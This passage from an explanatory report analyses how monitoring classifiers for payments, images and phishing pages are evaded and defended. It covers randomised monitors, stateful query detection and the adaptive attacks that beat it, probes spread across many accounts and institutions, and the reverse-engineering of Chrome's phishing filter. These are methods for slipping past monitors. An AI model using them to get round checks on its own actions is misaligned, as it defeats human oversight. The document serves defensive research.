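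The small reduction in joint misses that Gorbett and colleagues measured could therefore matter a great deal to an attacker or not at all, depending on whether using models from different families eliminates the inputs that every model misses or only some ordinary mistakes. Their data cannot settle this because they did not search for such inputs. A low average correlation does not rule out a shared blind spot either, since the second pool has one even though its correlation is lower than most of those measured in real models.

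### What diversity should mean for a buyer

An institution that adds a second monitor has to weigh accuracy against independence. Suppose its present monitor misses 10 percent of harmful inputs. If the second monitor is from the same family, also misses 10 percent, and has misses that correlate with the first's at 0.36, the two together miss 4.2 percent. If it is from a different family, the correlation is only 0.26, but it misses 15 percent, so the two together miss 4.3 percent and the benefit of independence is lost. If the institution acts whenever either monitor flags something, it also gets the false alarms of both.

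Whether models come from different vendors is a poor guide to whether they fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that vendors train on overlapping public data, start from common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It also cites a study of AI-written programs in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Differences in how models produce their answers are not a much better guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found only a modest link between these differences and correlated failures, partly because current models differ so little.

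Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why monitors may all fail on the same input. One is missing data. If a type of fraud makes up one case in 1,000, a training sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. Every model trained on that sample may then miss this fraud, however many models there are. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1 percent takes about 4,600 cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

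The other cause is chance in the training process, such as the random starting weights. Retraining on the same data can help in this case, as long as most random starts lead to the right verdict. Suppose a single model has a 5 percent chance of misjudging an input, and that for a given random start, a fresh training sample changes the verdict at most 1 percent of the time. Under Cohen and colleagues' bound, the chance that three models retrained on the same data all misjudge the input is then 0.8 percent or less, for at least 90 percent of training samples. Three models trained on independent data would all misjudge it 0.0125 percent of the time.

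Independent data therefore helps more than a new random start, and Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data between models in most cases. Under certain conditions, two models that each learn from half of the data fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails, even though each of the two is less accurate. One condition is that the classifiers the method can learn include a perfect one. Forty banks that pool their cases to train one monitor give up this independence in exchange for a more accurate model.

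These guarantees cover an input fixed in advance, such as a loan applicant's file, but an attacker chooses the input after the models exist. Cohen and colleagues also leave monitors that share a pretrained base model largely to future work.

A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which base model, teacher and training data its monitor uses, and then measure joint misses on harmful cases like those the buyer faces. An institution with few labelled cases can use a partial check from Gorbett and colleagues, who pair claims so that exactly one of each pair is true. Two models that each accept both claims in a pair must have made the same mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect a shared error when both models confidently accept the false claim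 and reject the true one.

A good result on ordinary cases doesn't cover the inputs an attacker would look for. To test those, the buyer can collect inputs that got past its first monitor, including ones from hired testers, and count how many the second monitor flags. Testers should also search for inputs that pass both monitors, because an attacker who knows about the second will try to get past it too.

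## Randomised monitors: what the proofs show and what tests find

An institution with two monitors can pick one at random for each input instead of running both, so that even an attacker who has studied both cannot tell which one will check the next attempt. It can also randomise a single monitor by varying the threshold or by adding noise to the input before the monitor processes it. Several proofs favour randomising, but some of the tests that seemed to confirm them used attacks that handle randomness poorly.

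### The game between monitor and attacker

Game theory treats the defender and the attacker as two players who each choose a strategy. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's best response is the strategy that does best against the other player's strategy. If the defender always uses the same monitor, an attacker who has learned its boundary can work out a best response and keep using it until the monitor changes.

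Suppose a bank owns monitors A and B, and a thief may have found three kinds of input. The table shows how often each kind passes.

| Thief's input | Bank always uses A | Bank always uses B | Bank tosses a coin each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, which fools only A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| b, which fools only B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| c, which fools both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the thief has only a and b, the coin toss cuts the success rate from 100 to 50 percent, even if the thief knows about the coin. The toss doesn't lower the success rate if the thief has c.

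A pure equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices that neither player would want to change after seeing the other's. Without c, this game has none. If the bank uses A, the thief sends a. The bank then does better with B, the thief switches to b, and the bank goes back to A. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random with set odds. Here the bank tosses a coin between A and B, the thief tosses one between a and b, and neither can gain by changing their own odds. The thief has to randomise too, because if the thief always sent a, a bank that noticed would switch to B.

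### What the proofs show

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, analyse this game for classifiers with two verdicts and an attacker who can alter every input by a limited amount. Without a penalty for altering inputs, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, even when this gains nothing. Pinot and colleagues therefore penalise the attacker, either for each input altered or for the size of the alterations. They prove that the game then has no pure equilibrium, because whenever the defender adjusts the classifier to the current best attack, a different attack becomes better.

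Their second theorem shows how to improve on any fixed classifier. The defender finds the best attack on it, adds a second classifier that does best against that attack, and picks between the two at random. If the first classifier gets enough weight, this mixture does better in the worst case than the first classifier alone. In one small example, an attacker can make the first classifier get eight data points wrong. Moving the boundary to block the attack prevents five of these errors but allows four new ones, leaving seven. The mixture makes six of the old attacks work only half the time and allows three new ones that also work half the time, so the attacker can expect 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 errors.

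The attacker in this proof cannot randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both players randomise and remove the penalty for altering inputs. They prove that the defender can always get arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium. In their example, an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input, but if the defender chooses between them at random with equal probability, the attacker can cause errors only 75 percent of the time.

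These theorems compare a mixture with certain fixed classifiers, and a better fixed one may exist. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any randomised classifier with two possible verdicts, some fixed classifier does at least as well against an attacker who faces no penalty for altering inputs. To see why, suppose each of the bank's two monitors blocks 1 percent of honest payments, never the same ones, and the thief has no input that gets past both.

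| Rule | Fraud that passes | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either monitor flags | 0% | 2% |
| Toss a coin between them | 50% | 1% |
| Block only if both flag | 100% | 0% |

The coin toss is exactly halfway between the two fixed rules on both measures. So whatever the bank loses from each missed fraud and each false alarm, it would lose no more under at least one of the fixed rules than under the coin toss. But the fixed rules require the bank to run both monitors on every payment, while the coin toss requires only one.

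Randomising may help more when there are more than two categories, according to *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025). This matters less for evasion, since the attacker usually cares only whether the input passes.

A defender who does want to mix two classifiers can check in advance whether it will help. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the exact condition. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier wrong, and let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but cannot fool both with the same alteration. Mixing helps only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture is then always half and half, and the attacker succeeds on a share

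½ × (η₁ + η₂ − P)

With η₁ = 50 percent, η₂ = 60 percent and P = 20 percent, mixing lowers the attacker's success to 45 percent. If P is 5 percent, the defender should always use the first classifier. Vorobeychik and Li had reached a similar conclusion for an attacker who tries to copy the monitor by querying it.

A larger set of classifiers also has limits. If an attacker can fool each of five classifiers on half of all inputs, no mixture of them can reduce the attacker's success rate below 10 percent. Reaching 10 percent would require classifiers with no weaknesses in common, which is unlikely given the measured overlap between models.

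### Early results and a failed defence

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a related idea on spam and malware. During training, they simulated a game in which both the classifier and the attacker randomised. They compared the resulting classifier with three other linear classifiers, one of which had no special defence. For spam, they trained each classifier on 1,000 emails from a public collection of 75,419 and tested it on about 2,000. For malware, they used about 6,000 malicious and 6,000 harmless PDF files. The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly and, with PDFs, could only add content, because removing some might break the malware.

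The researchers set every classifier to flag 1 percent of legitimate items. Without an attack, all four detected spam about equally well. As the attacker changed more words, detection fell more slowly for the game-trained classifier than for the ordinary one. The PDF results were similar, except that the game-trained classifier did slightly worse when nobody was attacking. Game training tends to produce a tighter boundary around legitimate items, which forces attackers to imitate them more closely but can also cause more false alarms.

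Randomness probably did not produce these gains. One of the other classifiers, trained without randomness, also resisted attacks better than the ordinary one. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to both methods spreading weight more evenly across words, so that a spammer has to change more of them. They leave open how the improvement relates to randomising.

Pinot and colleagues reported a larger gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They trained one network to resist attacks and a second on the attacks that fooled the first, then used the second 20 percent of the time. Under attack, the mixture classified 55 percent of images correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single network trained to resist attacks. It did slightly worse on unaltered images, classifying 80 percent correctly compared with 83 percent for the single network.

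This result did not survive a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual test follows the average of the two networks' gradients. If one network is easiest to fool by moving an image left and the other by moving it up, the average points diagonally, and a small diagonal move may fool neither. An attacker who simply moved left would have succeeded half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers the networks one at a time, and retested the defence:

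| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Attack | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Standard | 45.7% |
| Random mixture of two | Usual test | 61.1% |
| Random mixture of two | Designed for mixtures | 40.7% |

The mixture was worse than the single network for all five network designs and all four image sets tested. Pinot and colleagues' proof still holds, but it assumes an ideal second classifier. The real second network was so easy to fool that using it at all weakened the defence.

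In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the members of a mixture to complement each other and tested them with their stronger attack. A mixture that picked one of four networks at random classified 52.1 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 48.7 percent for a single network. Using all four networks on every image, after training them by a different method, gave 52.15 percent but took four times as much computing. Good mixtures are therefore possible, but this one gained only a few percentage points over a single network, and its main advantage over a fixed combination was speed.

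### When the attacker can try again

The theorems count a single attempt on each input. Suppose instead that an input has a 20 percent chance of passing on each independent try. A thief who can submit it five times at no cost gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

With ten tries, the chance of getting past the monitor at least once is 89 percent. If the first flag ends the attempt, for example because the bank cancels the card, the chance stays at 20 percent. A fixed monitor returns the same verdict for the same input every time, so repeating an input gains the attacker nothing.

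Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The researchers tested it on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. They computed answers for 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped them into votes of different sizes, and compared the randomised defence with a fixed version that reused the same noise every time. The attacker only resubmitted the same image. As the number of tries grew, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defence's inventors had used.

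They then asked whether randomness helps against an attacker who has full access to the model and designs an alteration, using three published defences. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each vote used about five copies. For a second defence, which nudges noisy images back towards typical ones, the two versions were nearly identical. The third, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with an image-generating model:

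| Noise used by DiffPure | Attacked images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Always the same pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| New noise every time | 88% |

Cycling through three noise patterns worked as well as using new noise every time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, since the version with fixed noise keeps about three-quarters of the protection. But the 21-point gap between fixed and changing noise is substantial. It could reflect real protection, or the attack could work poorly against changing noise, as in the test that made the mixture of two networks look stronger than it was.

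Lucas and colleagues also object to randomness because an evaluator who fails to break a randomised defence cannot easily tell whether the defence is strong or the randomness merely disrupted the attack. An evaluator can check a fixed defence by brute force, trying every point on a grid in a small slice of the possible inputs. On one fixed defence that hides its gradients, this search found 95 percent of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of a standard gradient attack found 63 percent. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it.

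Later work partly supports this advice. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can replace a random classifier with a fixed one by drawing a set of noise samples in advance and taking a majority vote over them. With enough samples, the fixed classifier is very likely to be nearly as robust as the random one. The paper also reports that classifiers became more accurate when they were trained with the same samples they would later use in operation. By contrast, *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) restates the case for randomising when no single input defeats every model in the set and the attacker knows each model's probability of being chosen but not which one will be.

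The retry argument applies most directly to an attacker who needs only one success and can resend the same input without penalty. A randomised monitor can flag an attacker who needs many successes more often than a fixed one does. Suppose a fixed monitor passes one in five of a thief's variations on a payment. The thief is flagged four times on average before finding a variation that works, and can then reuse it without being flagged until the bank repairs the monitor. If a randomised monitor instead passes each variation 20 percent of the time, the thief is flagged four times on average for every success. Over forty successes, the thief is flagged about 4 times by the fixed monitor and 160 times by the randomised one.

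Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness makes query-based attacks less effective. Suppose a monitor reverses one verdict in five at random. An attacker searching for the boundary by repeated halving could send each query 15 times and use the majority verdict. The earlier 24-query search would then take 360 queries, with about a 90 percent chance that every majority was right. But no bank could use such a monitor, because it would block a fifth of honest payments. Randomising only borderline cases would be more acceptable to customers, but it would slow the attacker less.

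### How often to draw

An operator can randomise once per query, once per period (such as a week), or once per institution. The table compares these options for forty banks that draw from the same five models.

| New draw | What the attacker can learn | Effect on honest users | Effect of sharing five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query | Repeating an input reveals how often it passes | The same payment may fail and then pass a minute later, and a reviewer cannot reproduce the decision unless the bank logged the draw | Every bank has the same odds, so what works at one works equally often at all |
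| Every week | Verdicts are consistent until the switch, so there is nothing to average | Verdicts change from week to week, and an appeal may reach a different model | As few as three well-chosen probes could show which of the five is in use |
| Once per bank | Verdicts at each bank stay consistent, and trying several banks reveals which share a model | A bank can recheck its decisions, but customers get different treatment elsewhere | Each model protects eight banks on average, and learning it opens all eight |

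The benefit of randomising depends heavily on how much each flag costs the thief. In the earlier illustration, learning a monitor costs $50,000, and each of the forty banks suffers ten successes of $2,000 before it repairs. Suppose the banks instead pick one of five unrelated models at random for each query, and the thief learns only one of them. The thief's input then passes a fifth of the time. If retries are free, the thief still gets ten successes at each bank and makes $750,000, the same as against one fixed monitor. But the 400 successes come with about 1,600 flags, so the attack loses money if each flag costs the thief more than about $470.

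If each bank instead draws one model and keeps it, a thief who learns one model can get past the monitors at eight banks and earn $110,000. Free retries no longer help, because the other 32 banks flag the input every time. The attack becomes unprofitable only if no more than two banks share a model, which would take at least twenty unrelated models. Five would be far too few, even though no outsider knows which bank has which model.

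Banks could also tie the draw to the card, so that retrying a payment on the same card always gives the same verdict. This would make decisions easier to explain and would protect against a thief with one card, though a thief with many cards would still get many draws.

### Secret thresholds and secret models

Varying the threshold takes fewer resources than other forms of randomisation, because it needs only one model. In the invented payment monitor, a payment scores 6 points per hundred dollars and 9 per attempt. With a known threshold of 75, a thief on the third attempt can take just under $800. If the bank instead draws the threshold evenly between 65 and 85 for each payment, the thief can still take just under $633 every time by staying below 65. This is the thief's best choice, because the growing risk of being flagged outweighs the gain from asking for more. The secret threshold reduces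 the thief's takings by about a fifth, but it also blocks an honest customer making an $800 payment on the third attempt half the time.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out how a defender should choose such thresholds when false alarms count against the defender. In their game, an attacker who is detected keeps the proceeds of the attack but incurs a penalty, such as the loss of future earnings. They find that the defender has to randomise, and needs to do so only among thresholds on how much an attack is worth to the attacker. The defender should choose each threshold with a probability roughly in proportion to how much the attacker's reward rises at that point.

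For example, suppose detection costs a thief $1,000. The bank never flags payments of $300, flags $400 payments 10 percent of the time, $500 payments 20 percent of the time, and so on. A $400 payment then earns the thief $400 − $100 = $300 on average, and a $500 payment earns $500 − $200 = $300. Larger thefts bring no extra profit, and the bank does not have to block every large payment. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) likewise finds that the best defence in its model is to pick at random among threshold classifiers. Both results depend on the attacker losing something when caught. If the thief could get a new card for free, the flags would not deter theft.

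An attacker facing a secret threshold, or one that has moved, can make a larger change to be safe. If the choice of model is secret, a change that lowers one model's score may not lower another's, even if the attacker makes it larger. The attacker has to find an input that passes several models or accept being flagged often. But models are much more expensive to build and maintain than thresholds, and a vendor that adapts five of them from one base may leave the same blind spot in all five, which an attacker could exploit without knowing which model the bank has drawn.

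## Experiments on detecting the probing itself

One probe can look like any other input, but a search for the decision boundary usually takes hundreds or thousands of probes, most of them small variations on the same input. A monitor that checks each input separately cannot detect this pattern. In stateful detection, the operator keeps a record of past inputs and looks for sequences that resemble a search. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on image classifiers.

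### Counting similar queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that keeps a separate query history for each account. It stores each queried image as 256 numbers, produced by a neural network trained to give similar numbers for an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account. They set the threshold so that only 0.1 percent of ordinary training images would set off an alarm if someone submitted them all in random order.

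Attackers lose an account each time they trigger an alarm, so Chen and colleagues counted how many accounts an attack used up. Their attackers saw only the classifier's labels and tried to get a given CIFAR-10 photograph misclassified by changing it slightly.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
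| Estimates the gradient, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Estimates the gradient, disguises its queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Uses a practice model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector can raise an alarm only after 50 earlier queries. An account lasted about 51 queries under the unmodified attacks and about 138 when the queries were disguised. The attack that used a practice model lost the fewest accounts but seldom succeeded, even though its task was easier than the others'. An attacker using only one account would have to pad the search with unrelated queries. If the detector stored 10,000 queries per account, this padding would raise the cost of the best attack from about $20 to $1,500 at Google's prices at the time.

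The detector does not protect against an attacker who will accept any error. The classifier mislabelled 8 percent of ordinary images, so such an attacker would need only about 13 tries. A fraudster with many stolen cards and many shops to choose from falls between this attacker and one who needs a specific error, because the payment has to be worth something but need not resemble any particular payment.

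### One record for all accounts

Closing accounts does little to stop attackers who can open new ones cheaply. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. An honest user who triggers a false alarm loses only one answer.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear. It then runs overlapping strips of 20 or 50 values through a one-way hash, which turns each strip into a code that can't practically be reversed. The 50 highest codes form the image's fingerprint. Similar images share most of their codes, so Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any earlier query. A secret random value in the hash prevents attackers from calculating fingerprints themselves.

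Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image sets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after 2 to 7 queries. It flagged at least 95 percent of the queries in four of the attacks and 62 to 95 percent in the fifth, and it falsely flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary images. No attacker who kept going after rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries.

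On CIFAR-10, they also tested the 2019 detector against attackers who continued from a new account after each alarm. These attackers succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time. The detector flagged less than 2 percent of their queries, because it clears its history after an alarm and then needs 50 more queries before it can raise another. The detector may still work well where each new account requires a different identity document, but not where accounts are nearly free.

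### Attacks that adapt to the detector

When Blacklight refuses a query, the attacker learns immediately, and without losing an account, that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that attackers can use this feedback to keep their queries just dissimilar enough to avoid rejection. They adapted six standard attacks and ran them against four detectors, including Blacklight, the 2019 detector and one that protects a malware classifier. Against the strongest detector, adapting the attacks raised the best success rate from nearly 0 to almost 100 percent on several datasets. Several modified versions of the detectors did no better.

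A stricter detector would have caught more of these queries but also rejected more honest ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for a broad class of detectors. In their simplest model, honest images are well spread out, and each probe is a random variation on an earlier query. If e is the chance that a probe lands too far from that query to look similar, then

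detection rate ≤ 1 − e × (1 − false alarm rate)

If e is 30 percent and the detector raises false alarms on 0.1 percent of honest queries, it can catch at most about 70 percent of probes. Accepting a false alarm rate of 10 percent raises that limit only to 73 percent.

Attackers can increase e by spreading their probes more widely, but they then learn less from each answer, because the answers describe a larger area around the input and give a poorer estimate of which way to move. Hooda and colleagues confirmed both effects for Blacklight and a similar detector, using samples of up to a million images.

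Later detectors try to improve the trade-off by using more information than the distance between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, building a graph of the whole history. In this graph, an attack appears as a cluster of variations around one point, then a step, then another cluster, while honest queries are mostly scattered. Keeping individual queries a little further apart doesn't remove this pattern. In tests on four image sets, the adapted attack from 2023 succeeded 4.08 percent of the time against this method, compared with 77.63 percent against Blacklight. The method's false alarm rate was 0.04 percent.

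In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a check on the classifier's scores. The method groups similar queries, using a looser standard than Blacklight's, and then runs a statistical test for drift in the scores of each group of at least 15. Scores drift during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers. Stills from a security camera resemble one another as closely as an attacker's queries do, but their scores vary without any trend.

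The harmless images in their main test included 2,000 camera stills alongside 5,000 unrelated pictures. On ImageNet, the new method detected nearly all attack queries, with an average false alarm rate of 6 percent. Blacklight's false alarm rate was 42 percent, hundreds of times the rate its designers had measured on ordinary test images. Tuning Blacklight to avoid these false alarms reduced its detection rate to 54 percent. A measured false alarm rate is therefore of little use unless the harmless traffic in the test resembles the traffic the detector will face. Many payments, such as monthly subscription charges, are as repetitive as camera stills, and an AI agent that retries a failed step may send nearly the same action ten times in a row.

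Lee and colleagues also report that the 2023 attack did not succeed against their method within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they used only 20 images from each of two sets, and their version of the attack also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported almost complete success against Blacklight.

Unmodified attacks on image classifiers are easy to detect, but attackers who adapt can defeat the detectors published up to 2023. The two newer methods have resisted the 2023 attack, but their own designers ran the tests, and that attack was developed against older detectors. An attack that disguises the shape of its history or the drift in its scores might do better. It is also unclear how well any of these methods would work for text, where an attacker can reword a message completely without changing its meaning. Li and colleagues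 left language to future work when they introduced Blacklight.

### What a flagged query costs

Most experiments on query attacks, like the theory, count every query equally. Because a flagged query can cost an account, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose measuring

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × penalty

By this measure the standard attacks are wasteful, since the monitor flags half or more of their queries. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with plenty of eggs can start in the middle and keep halving the range, but with only one egg they have to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time.

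In the earlier worked example, the search by halving drew 21 flags in 24 queries. An attacker who instead approached each of the three crossing points from the passing side in steps of 0.01 would need 253 queries, but the monitor would flag only 3. The slower search is better for the attacker if the penalty for a flag is more than about 13 times the basic burden of making a query.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks on this principle and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One redesigned attack needed only two to three times as many queries in total, but others needed 350 to 1,420 times as many. Increases that large make sense only if a flagged query is around a thousand times worse for the attacker than one that passes.

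They also tested the redesigned attack, which aims to draw fewer flags, on a commercial filter for explicit images, using 200 pictures. The original attack made 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. The redesigned one made 311, of which it flagged 79. On a platform that restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta's published rules do, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The redesigned attack is better for the attacker even when a flag is no worse than having to make one more query.

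Passing queries also use up an attacker's accounts. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) note that some of the redesigned attacks make about a million passing queries for every hundred flagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations and allows 2,400 posts a day, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the passing ones about 400. Their framework plans the search according to how heavily a flagged query counts relative to a passing one. When both count equally, it halves the search range at each step, and as flagged queries count for more, it takes smaller steps. In some settings this improved on earlier attacks by up to 40 percent.

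These savings depend on the institution punishing only flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues did not design their attacks to escape stateful detection, which is meant to catch sequences like their long series of tiny steps on the passing side. An institution that penalises flags and also counts similar passing queries would hinder both strategies. It would have to keep a record of the inputs it approves, most of which come from honest customers.

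### Probes spread over many institutions

An attacker can probe a shared monitor through many different institutions. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 probes and sends 25 through each of forty institutions, and a detector raises an alarm once it has recorded 50 similar queries.

| Arrangement | Similar probes in any one record | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Each institution keeps its own record | 25 | No |
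| A vendor runs the monitor but keeps a record for each client | 25 | No |
| A vendor compares queries across all clients | 1,000 | Yes, after 5 percent of the search |
| Each institution runs its own copy and reports nothing | At most 25 | No |
| The attacker practises on a private copy | 0 | No |

Running the monitor as a hosted service is therefore not enough to detect this search. The vendor has to compare queries across clients as well as across accounts. The 2019 detector checks each account only against its own history, so it would miss the search even if it ran on the vendor's machines.

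A lower alarm level helps institutions that keep separate stores, but not enough. Blacklight usually reacts to the second query in a series. If each of the forty institutions ran it with its own store, an attacker could still get about forty answers before the first rejection, more than enough for the 24-query search in the worked example. With a shared store, the attacker would get about one answer.

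Pooling also increases false alarms, because a larger store holds more honest queries that a new one might resemble by chance. If comparing honest queries with one institution's store wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, and each further store adds the same independent chance of a false match, comparing them with forty stores wrongly flags about 3.9 percent. The vendor would then have to require closer matches, which would let an attacker avoid detection with smaller differences between probes.

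Keeping a record of queries does not help against an attacker who practices on a private copy of the monitor. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect attacks prepared offline, and suggest combining it with a classifier trained to resist inputs that transfer from other models. In their test, this training reduced the success rate of one transferred attack from 73.8 to 14.4 percent, but it nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary images, from 7.8 to 14.6 percent. A bank could not accept a comparable rise in false alarms just because a vendor chose to hand out copies.

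### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best public evidence of coordinated, large-scale querying comes from AI companies whose competitors want to copy their models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of training models on answers from its model Claude. Anthropic said the companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

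Individual requests often looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. There were also signs outside the text of the requests. Accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and request metadata helped link the campaigns to particular companies. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

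Closing accounts did not stop the campaigns, because the resellers who supplied access replaced the closed accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspect requests with those of unrelated customers. This supports Blacklight's assumption that a determined attacker can get as many accounts as needed, at least where opening one requires little proof of identity.

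A search for a monitor's boundary would probably be harder to detect than distillation, because it can take far fewer queries. The distillation in this case averaged about 670 answers per account, while a search of 1,000 probes spread over the same 24,000 accounts would leave most of them with none. Anthropic also published no false alarm rate, cannot know how many campaigns it missed, and competes with the companies it accused. Still, its report suggests that a vendor should look for shared payment details and timing as well as similar inputs, since an attacker who rewords every query may still pay for all the accounts in the same way.

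### The price of pooling records

Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason they store a compact form. One-way hashes offer more protection, but they protect payments less well than photographs because a payment has few details, many of them easy to guess. Anyone who knows the secret value used in the hash could compute the fingerprint of a suspected payment and check whether it is in the store. Forty banks that want to compare fingerprints must all use the same secret value or trust one party to do the hashing.

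Deleting records sooner protects customers but also helps attackers. Li, Shan and colleagues considered an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes when Blacklight next deletes all its records. The fastest attack took 1,092 cycles, or about three years if the operator deletes the records daily. With hourly deletion, it would take about six weeks.

Pooling can also affect competition. A bank's records could show its rivals how many customers it has and where they shop, and competition authorities may object to rivals sharing this information. If a vendor holds the pool instead, it can detect searches that a newcomer with two clients would miss. That gives institutions a reason to choose the largest vendor, which deepens the monoculture. Mistakes would also spread further. If the pool wrongly links a customer to a search, that customer could lose access to all forty banks.

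Institutions could share far less data than a common store of queries requires. Anthropic, for example, says it passes technical indicators of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But a company can share an indicator only after it has noticed suspicious activity. In the example of 25 probes at each of 40 institutions, no institution would have anything to report.

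## Filters in use that attackers can test in private: phishing and malware

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or email provider to steal passwords. Phishers put up new pages all the time, and a list of known bad addresses can't include a page that went up a few minutes ago. The Chrome browser therefore also examines pages on the user's computer, with a filter it downloads from Google. Anyone who installs Chrome gets a copy of this filter, so a phisher can test pages on it for as long as they like.

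### How researchers took Chrome's filter apart

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues examined the filter at a time when Chrome had over a billion users. It was a logistic regression, like the invented payment monitor that an attacker could copy with three queries, but with 2,130 rules:

log-odds = sum over all rules of weight × product of the rule's feature values

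score = e^(log-odds) ÷ (1 + e^(log-odds))

Almost every rule used one to four features, such as whether the page had a form, which phrases it contained and which sites it linked to. Chrome treated pages that scored 0.5 or more as suspicious.

The researchers could read the weights in the browser's memory, but Google had stored the features as one-way hashes. They hashed words, phrases and web addresses from public collections and looked for matches. After about a day of computing, they had identified 815 of the 1,009 features. They could then read 84.8 percent of the rules completely and another 9.2 percent in part.

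The researchers used this knowledge to alter 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection, and opened the results in the latest version of Chrome. All 100 passed the filter when the researchers added features it associated with legitimate pages, and also when they removed suspicious features instead. On average, two to four additions were enough, depending on the type of feature.

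One of the pages, which imitated the login page of the American bank Chase, originally scored 0.9986 (log-odds of 6.57). Adding six phrases cut the score to 0.2784 (log-odds of −0.95), so each phrase lowered the log-odds by about 1.25 on average. If a filter just adds up the weights of its rules, an attacker who knows those weights can pick the most useful phrases from a list.

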